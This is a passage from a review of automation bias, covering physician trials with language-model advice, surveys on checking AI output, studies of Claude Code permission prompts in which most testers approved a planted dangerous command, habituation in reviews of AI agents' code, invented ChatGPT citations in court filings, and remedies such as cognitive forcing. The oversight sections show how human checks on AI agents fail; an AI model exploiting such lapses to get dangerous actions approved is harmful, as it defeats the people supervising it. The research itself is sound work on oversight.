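A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the design in 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT, but gave everyone three flawed recommendations out of six. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which combined accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The traffic light may have prompted them to check doubtful cases more carefully, or they may have deferred to the three other models. Either could raise their scores, but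 only checking would protect them from an error that all the models shared.

### Advice that comes with its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians used a language model's advice, including mistakes the model made on its own. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer and had to judge whether each cited passage supported it before deciding whether to change their own answer.

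Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. Readers can reconstruct all 736 decisions from the published counts.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right alone | 473 | 48 (gave up the right answer in 17) |
| Physician wrong alone | 171 (corrected 110) | 44 |

CORA was right 644 times (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. Wrong advice led them to abandon 17 correct answers, but they also failed to correct 61 of their own errors after seeing the right answer. Underreliance therefore lowered accuracy more than overreliance did.

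Those 17 cases are 2% of all decisions, well below the pathologists' 7% and the older range of 6% to 11%. But they are 35% of the 48 cases in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong.

Physicians' responses to CORA depended heavily on whether its citations seemed convincing. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they judged that none did. The same judgment helped them when CORA was right, since they adopted 77% of its answers that seemed supported and 34% of those that did not.

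A cited passage greatly reduces the effort of checking, as the highlighted paths did in the maze experiments. But errors are harder to see in a passage, because it can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, while a wrong path in the maze visibly crossed a wall. The physicians also checked CORA only against material that CORA had selected, and they were instructed not to look elsewhere. People who check this way have made an effort to verify the answer, and may therefore trust it more than the check justifies.

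The evidence that citations caused the deference is limited. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and physicians judged them after seeing the answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

Clinicians' confidence also seems to be a poor guide to whether they have made a mistake. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. They felt more confident and found the work less taxing with the chatbot, even when they had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

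### Improving on a bad recommendation

Each of these experiments had a right answer, but treatment decisions are often matters of degree, and a doctor can use part of a recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option in advance. The AI looked up similar past patients and favoured the treatments followed by the fewest deaths, and it was not a language model.

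In records of 6,928 patients, following this AI was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, and the experiment used cases of those kinds. Physicians working alone chose one of the best-rated treatments 47.1% of the time, while physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time. Always following that recommendation would have led to one of the best-rated treatments 31.8% of the time.

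They managed this while still using the AI's advice. They chose its exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen it. The increase was about as large when the plan was poor as when it was good, which looks like undiscerning reliance. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away from it, for instance accepting the fluids and changing the drugs, and these plans were much more often among the best. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

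A measure that records only whether people accepted or rejected the advice would miss these adjustments. These results are tentative, because the improvement over unaided physicians was not quite significant (p = 0.077) and the analysis of neighbouring plans was secondary. Physicians did no better with softer forms of advice, scoring 47.9% when they saw two or three options to consider and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid. When the AI wrongly listed a good treatment among those to avoid, physicians' use of it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

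### Error rates and waiting patients

The researchers made the advice wrong in 30% of the main mammography set and half of the chatbot cases because they could not otherwise have observed many errors with a few dozen busy doctors. Overall accuracy in such experiments is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a clinic where the AI errs less often. If the inexperienced and most experienced radiologists kept their accuracy rates with correct and incorrect advice, but the AI was wrong only 5% of the time, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy would be 77% instead of 62%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from about ten percentage points to four.

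However, they might not keep the same rates. Lyell and colleagues note that as automation becomes more accurate, people become more prone to automation bias and less able to detect the remaining failures. A doctor who has seen a system succeed 200 times may be more likely to miss its next error than the radiologists were after ten. As in the delegation model, that doctor's patients may still be better off overall.

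Nearly all of these tests also used images or written cases, with no patients waiting to be seen. Participants who were unsure could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines normally come from the number of specimens they have to assess, not from a time limit on each one. At work, a pathologist can hurry through five easy slides to spend an extra minute on a hard one, but the experiment allowed ten seconds per slide, whether easy or hard.

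## Surveys, interviews and records of everyday use

Outside experiments, people choose which AI outputs to check and how long to spend on each, as pathologists do when working through a day's slides. Researchers study these choices through surveys and interviews or by examining software records. People tend to overstate how much they check, however, and a program's records leave out checks made outside it.

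### What people say about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to each give three real examples of this use. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

Participants also counted setting a clear goal, rewriting a prompt or changing the tone of an email as critical thinking, so the 59% is not the share of outputs they checked. When they described what they had done, 114 mentioned comparing the output with an outside source or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned looking up sources that the AI had cited.

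Confidence predicted whether participants reported thinking critically, but the type of task did not. The odds that they did halved with each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, and rose by about 30% with each additional point of confidence in their own ability. People may be right to think less about the output of a system that is good at the task, but Lee and colleagues had no record of which outputs were right, so they couldn't test whether participants' confidence in the AI was justified.

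They sorted the reasons for not thinking critically into barriers of awareness, motivation and ability.

| Barrier | Reason | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Awareness | The task was trivial | 55 |
| Awareness | The output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Motivation | Lack of time | 44 |
| Motivation | Not part of their job | 11 |
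| Ability | Could not easily judge the answer | 58 |
| Ability | Could not easily improve the answer | 72 |

These counts come from free-text answers, so the 44 are people who brought up time themselves, and others may have been just as short of it. One of the 44 was a sales representative who had to reach a daily quota to keep the job. The representative used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. A marketing writer left checking to colleagues, which may be reasonable if the colleagues do check.

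Calling a trivial task an awareness barrier is also debatable, because someone who doesn't check a social media post may have correctly judged that a mistake in it would do no harm. Lee and colleagues accept that relying on AI may be tolerable when little is at stake, but they worry that people who never practise on small tasks will be unprepared for important ones.

In about 55% of the relevant examples, participants said that evaluating and quality checking took less effort with AI than without it. In about 16%, they said it took more. The reduction could mean that AI made evaluation easier or that people did less of it.

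For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked about checking more directly, in an online survey with open questions for 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on how much a mistake would matter. One participant reported being more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when their own knowledge was less help in judging the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. The second condition fits the earlier calculation, in which people who can't spot errors at a glance have more reason to check deliberately.

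Ryser and colleagues suggest that most people who didn't check lacked expertise and domain knowledge. The evidence is thin, because only about six people explained why they didn't. The two quoted were mistaken about the AI rather than ignorant of the subject. One thought ChatGPT was reputable, and the other trusted that it took its information from valid Google sources.

Some participants who said they always checked also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. The fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues also suggests that people overstate how much they check. About a third of its participants opened no web page for any of the answers, although some may have asked another AI system. That is much higher than the 11% of survey respondents who said they never checked, but the experiment's questions had no consequences for participants' lives.

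Larger surveys seem to show much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another by EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified it regularly. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 62% of respondents checked selectively or never. All of them left some output unchecked, so a question about ever doing so would have given a figure close to KPMG's.

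People may be franker about their colleagues than about themselves. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which the software and information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common choice (34%), ahead of misaligned incentives (27%). Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer linked the two, saying that people with incentives to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI. The survey measured opinions about risk, not how often bank staff skipped checks.

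In the same article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours checking them. Doing the work by hand might be quicker. Hall adds that companies under pressure to call the agent a success can easily omit the checking time from their reports. Staff expected to deliver the advertised savings would then have little choice but to check less.

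### Checking with a poor connection

Looking something up also requires a working connection and a source worth consulting. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. The title is their term for the extra work people must do when an AI system is badly suited to their language, culture or infrastructure. Of the 385 people whose answers fitted the researchers' categories, 43% complained that AI tools loaded slowly or needed a stronger internet signal.

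Connection problems should discourage checking, because each search uses more data and takes longer. Among people with these problems, 80.7% said they checked AI output against other sources, compared with 87.2% of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 14 percentage points to a slight increase.

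Oyemike and colleagues' definition of checking makes such a difference hard to detect. They counted anyone who reported cross-checking with any outside source as having checked, so a person who had searched Google for one answer counted the same as a person who verified everything. In the whole sample, 84.6% met this definition. The sample was also young, well educated and recruited online, and the people with the worst connections probably never saw the survey. The researchers did not measure how much time or data a check used.

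The clearest difference was that people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to check than people who did not (91.5% against 80.8%). Oyemike and colleagues interpret checking as a way of coping with unreliable answers, but people also discover that answers are unreliable by checking them. Like the agents in Biswas's simulation, some people who reported no wrong answers may not have looked for any.

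### Questioning a chatbot and correcting an agent

AI companies can observe what people type instead of asking them to remember it. For a report on AI fluency, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its AI model Claude from one week in January 2026. About one in eight produced an output such as code or a document. In these conversations, users were more likely than in the others to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (14.5), but less likely to point out missing context (5.2), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

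People can check an AI's output outside the conversation, for example by running code or showing a draft to a colleague, even when the output is so polished that it may look as if it needs no questions. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe these checks. Its sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who took the first answer and closed the window. A company's records are therefore least informative about the most careful users, who check elsewhere, and the least careful, who leave at once.

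Longer tasks provide more evidence of what happens when the AI goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for the user. Claude read the transcripts and rated how much each user seemed to know about the subject of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on an accounting script.

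| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per instruction | About 5 | About 12 |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The experts delegated more work with each instruction and still recovered from trouble more often, roughly as one would expect if knowledge helps people notice errors without checking every step. Most of the improvement in overall success came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough for most of the benefit.

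The way Claude rated users' expertise accounts for some of this pattern. Its ratings depended partly on what users asked it to verify and on who corrected whom. A verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests. A user who asked for tests was therefore more likely to get both a high rating and a verified success, even if the finished program was no better than a novice's.

### Approving an agent's actions

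Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could turn the prompts off, and those with more experience did so more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does between a user's messages), compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

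Anthropic interprets this as experienced users shifting from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. They may be watching, but the numbers are weak evidence of it. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The share of sessions without approval prompts and the share of turns with an interruption both roughly doubled, so interruptions may have risen only because there were more sessions in which interrupting was the only way to object. People who disliked the agent would probably have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so experience alone may not explain the difference.

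Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. However, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, and rejecting it early can prevent a lot of wasted work.

An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence of how closely people check commands. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who rejected 30 of the 1,000 at random would approve 97% and would usually let all five dangerous ones through.

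Anthropic measured scrutiny directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts more often than careful readers, so some of the decline may come from comparing different people. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that manual review works badly. Still, most people approved an obviously dangerous command, which is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 97% approval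 rate.

Approving commands without reading them may still be a reasonable response to so many prompts. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous and reading each one properly took ten seconds, a user would spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command they found. That would be worthwhile if it prevented the deletion of a company's database, but not of a scratch file. Users can't do this calculation if they don't know how common or harmful dangerous commands are.

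### Reviewing agents' code

On the code-sharing website GitHub, programmers submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before the changes become part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. Each of the 400 reviewers had done at least ten of these reviews, so the researchers could follow the same people as they gained experience.

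| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often in the later half, while 28% approved less often.

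Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were reliable would approve more but inspect just as closely. But a rational reviewer would also inspect a more reliable agent's work less, as in the delegation model. Comments also record only the problems that reviewers raised, so they don't measure how carefully reviewers read. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would find fewer problems, write fewer comments and approve more, even if they read every line.

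All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. In their data, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the code. But reviewers may also learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, which would improve the code they receive as they gain experience.

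Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for those written by humans in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of humans'. By June, the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about ten points higher. Some of the early rejections of agents' work may have been underreliance that reviewers corrected with experience.

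The reviews provide only slight evidence of time pressure. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog and spent less time on each request once they reached it. The data include only the total delay, so they don't show how long reviewers spent reading. Counting the defects later found in approved code would be a better test of whether the reviews got worse.

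### Invented cases in court filings

Courts sometimes find out which check of an AI's output a person skipped. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research told the judge that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions, so when he couldn't find one of the cases, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. In 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, in part because they had stood by the cases after the other side questioned them.

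In a Colorado disciplinary case from the same year, a lawyer used ChatGPT to find cases for a type of motion he had never written before and did not read the cases. *The Washington Post* reported that he was two years out of law school and that his bosses had just added another case to his workload. But lack of time cannot explain everything he did, since he discovered before the hearing that the citations were wrong or fictitious, did not tell the court, and then blamed an intern.

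Lawyers who face punishment have a reason to blame a mistake on ignorance or exhaustion, so their explanations are not neutral evidence. Court decisions also cover only the failures, leaving out lawyers who were equally busy but looked up every case, and those who skipped the check but happened to file real citations. If 60% of lawyers who filed invented citations blamed a deadline, that would suggest that deadlines raised the risk only if fewer than 60% of other lawyers using AI were also working to one.

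### Targeting in the war on Iran

Military targeting is done at speed, and mistakes can kill people. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-supported Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026.

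We can't tell how long anybody spent on the school from the rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many people can review targets at the same time and may have approved some of them long before the strikes. The reported causes also imply different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer could have checked the AI's output against it and found that the two agreed. If officials ignored warnings, somebody had noticed a problem, and more checking would have helped only if the people in charge had acted on the results.

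## Ways to make people check more, or make checking cheaper

The right remedy for too little checking depends on why people don't check. A link to the relevant clause of the statute would help a caseworker who doesn't know where to look, but not one who never opens links. A forced pause might make a hasty caseworker read the clause, but it would also lengthen the queue of callers.

Some remedies change the reward for checking. Pay combined with feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective. In Huang and colleagues' model, rewarding checks makes workers less likely to delegate tasks they would have done better by hand. Most researchers have instead changed what people see on the screen.

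### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Designers of AI systems have long hoped that explaining an answer would help people notice when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, such as which facts about a defendant counted most toward a prediction of reoffending. A person can understand such an explanation completely and still not know whether the prediction is right.

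Highlighting text can help people check an AI's answer in one task and mislead them in another. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, so the person can check the answer by reading one sentence. In another example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so someone who reads only the highlighted words will find the wrong answer plausible.

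An explanation may also let a person verify only part of an answer. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted path through a maze shows that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest of three exits. To confirm that it is the nearest, a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, the explanations in Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles let people confirm that a medicine was valid, but not that it was the best one.

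Fok and Weld compared 29 earlier results to see when people with AI explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation enabled verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies when the results were already available. It also isn't always obvious in advance whether an explanation will enable verification. Written arguments for answers to multiple-choice questions appear in both groups, and the ones counted as enabling verification were interactive.

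### Tools that point to the evidence

*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and marks the words, chart or part of a map that supports each claim. In a test with 92 people, marking the evidence raised the accuracy of their checks from 65% to 77% and reduced the average time from 73 seconds to 67. Remedies that improve accuracy often take more time, so even a small saving is notable. However, checking answers was the participants' task, and people who don't intend to check may ignore the marks.

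The kind of support people get when checking also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

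People with either kind of help were faster than people with the full article. People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, while people with explanations missed more errors. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a paragraph from the article is evidence and an explanation is mostly an argument. But the researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. A model told to look for errors might have helped more. Irons and colleagues also suggest that the full article may be better for checking complex answers.

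Pointers to evidence are least useful when something is missing. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence an AI system has retrieved before it shows the answer. In an earlier version, if someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system could look up gout but fail to recognise spinach as something to look up. The user had to notice that spinach was absent from a table. Six researchers with food-science experience tried the finished tool and used their own knowledge to recognise gaps in its database. Users had no way to verify a fact that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge. Similarly, a caseworker who has never heard of a special rule for student housing will not notice that the chatbot's sources leave it out.

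### Making people think before they accept

Evidence on the screen only helps people who look at it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they can't accept advice immediately. For each pictured meal, 199 online participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time about which ingredient to remove.

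In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
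| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed its whole suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Complexity rating (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI's suggestion of which ingredient to remove by 16 percentage points. Overreliance on the whole suggestion fell by four points, which was not statistically significant. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant.

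Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Given that error rate, the figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. If so, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, because it comes from overall averages that did not differ significantly, but it illustrates how overreliance can fall without overall accuracy improving.

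Fok and Weld also argue that reliance should count as appropriate when a person follows the AI because it is more likely than the person to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, getting people to reject more of a very accurate system's advice can make their reliance less appropriate.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants into two groups by their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased correct choices of which ingredient to remove by about 21 points in the high group and 17 points in the low group. For the whole decision, the improvements were 9 points in the high group (from 2% to 11%) and 3 points in the low group (from 3% to 6%), and the smaller one was not significant. Forcing therefore seems to be less helpful for people who dislike effortful thinking, though the gap was mainly in the whole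 decision, which was harder. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the low group rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

What a prompt asks people to think about also makes a difference. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly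 from people who had no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, although it had the worst results, so user ratings would be a poor way to choose between prompts.

### Extra steps under a deadline

A 30-second wait for each of 60 chatbot answers would add up to half an hour. For a caseworker with two minutes left, a single wait would use a quarter of that time without providing any new information. Writing down an answer such as "thirty days" before seeing the chatbot's would take only a few seconds, but it would take much longer if the problem required real work.

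In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, deciding before seeing the AI's answer still reduced overreliance under time pressure, but people took longer and their accuracy was about the same. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that deciding first could also cause underreliance if people have no time left to change their minds. Delaying access to a chatbot has a similar problem. Zhi and colleagues found that when people had ten minutes to write an essay, those who got the chatbot late wrote weak ones.

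Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing only where it is most likely to help, which would limit the time it takes. If hurried people decided first on only a quarter of the alien puzzles, they could complete about 27 in 20 minutes, compared with 22 if they always decided first and 29 if they never did. In Swaroop and colleagues' exploratory results, people who tend to overrely did better on hard puzzles when they decided first, so forcing may be best used with those people on hard puzzles.

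But mixing the two arrangements may increase overreliance. Without a timer, people who saw the AI's advice first on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who always saw it first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They did not find it among people with a timer, perhaps because those people were already relying heavily on the advice.

### Adapting to the user's trust

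A system could also intervene only when a user seems too trusting or too suspicious. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors make 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI. For each one, the doctors chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When the AI was wrong and doctors initially disagreed with it, those with high trust in it switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% for those with lower trust. But doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% for other doctors.

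These figures don't show how much harm the trust itself did. A doctor who knows less about the conditions will more often see the AI succeed where they failed, which is a good reason to trust it more. That doctor is also less likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis, however much they trust the AI.

The tests of remedies are better evidence, because Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned people to them. The system gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when a person's trust was above 8, and reasons in favour of its answer when trust was below 5. Srinivasan and Thomason tried both remedies with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions. The reasons against an answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, and the reasons in favour reduced underreliance when trust was low. Showing the same reasons all the time worked less well, possibly because people paid less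 attention to them.

They also tested the combination with a real language model and 60 members of the public. When trust was high, overreliance was 56% without the combination and 42% with it. When trust was low, underreliance was 65% without the combination and 44% with it. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause before the final decision reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra thinking, did not help people with low trust.

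A real system would have trouble knowing when to do any of this. The participants rated their trust after every question, which few users would put up with. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of answers, but none reliably identified when trust was high or low. The participants also learned the correct answer every time, which the caseworker rarely does.

High trust can also be justified if the AI is accurate enough. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it, so they had little reason to defer to it in general. If it had been right 98% of the time, giving the doctors reasons to doubt it would mostly have made them question correct diagnoses.

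### General and specific warnings

The simplest remedy is a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false information from AI systems, and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it examined. In one trial, the ChatGPT warning made no difference to whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

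Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. Adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and giving advice that only implied the answer all reduced overreliance in some conditions. However, they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

This is to be expected if people already know that AI makes mistakes. A general reminder gives the caseworker no reason to check the notice period rather than the housing office's phone number. Blanchard and colleagues think it is more promising to point people to the specific content that is likely to be wrong. In one study they review, describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

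The evidence for specific warnings is limited. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared risky and less risky kinds of content in the same experiment, so researchers don't know whether people naturally check medical or legal claims more closely than trivial ones. Specific warnings could also mislead people. If a chatbot flags every date and number, its users may assume that the rest of the text doesn't need checking.

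A general warning may not protect an organisation from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Choosing which outputs to check

None of these remedies gives people enough time to check everything, so people also need a way to choose which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot drafts 60 answers for the tenants' advice line, and the caseworker has time to check 15 before they go out. The answers fall into four groups. The expected harm of an answer is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the harm to the caller if it is.

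| Subject | Answers | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office opening hours | 15 | 40% | $20 | $8 |
| Deductions from deposits | 10 | 20% | $300 | $60 |
| Notice periods | 10 | 10% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Changing a tenant's locks | 25 | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |

Without any checks, the 60 answers contain about nine errors, and the total expected harm is $2,220. The next table compares four ways of choosing which 15 answers to check, assuming that every check takes equally long and that the caseworker corrects every error in the answers they check.

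| How the caseworker chooses | Errors caught on average | Harm prevented on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.3 | $555 |
| Most likely to be wrong | 6.0 | $120 |
| Most harmful if wrong | 0.15 | $300 |
| Highest expected harm | 2.0 | $1,300 |

If the caseworker ranks answers by expected harm, they check all ten notice periods and five of the answers about deposits. This prevents more than twice as much harm as random checking, although it catches slightly fewer errors. Of the four methods, ranking by the chance of error catches the most errors but prevents the least harm, because the caseworker spends all the available time on opening hours. An advice line that counted only the errors its staff caught would therefore reward this method.

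If some checks take longer than others, the caseworker should rank answers by expected harm per minute of checking. For example, if checking a deposit answer took 12 minutes and checking opening hours took one, the opening hours would come first, at $8 per minute against $5 for the deposit. When an AI agent carries out several steps, the timing of checks also matters, because later steps may depend on an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?*, a study described by Nguyen and colleagues, weighs the disruption of interrupting the user against the work that must be repeated if an error is found late.

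The caseworker may not know the error rates that the calculation requires. Suppose the caseworker learned the rules on notice periods before they changed, and wrongly thinks the chatbot gets them wrong only 1% of the time. Notice periods would fall to third place in the ranking, and the 15 checks would prevent $700 of harm instead of $1,300, which is still better than random checking. But if the caseworker also thought the error rate for deposits was 1%, all 15 checks would go to answers about locks and prevent only $300 of harm, much less than random checking would.

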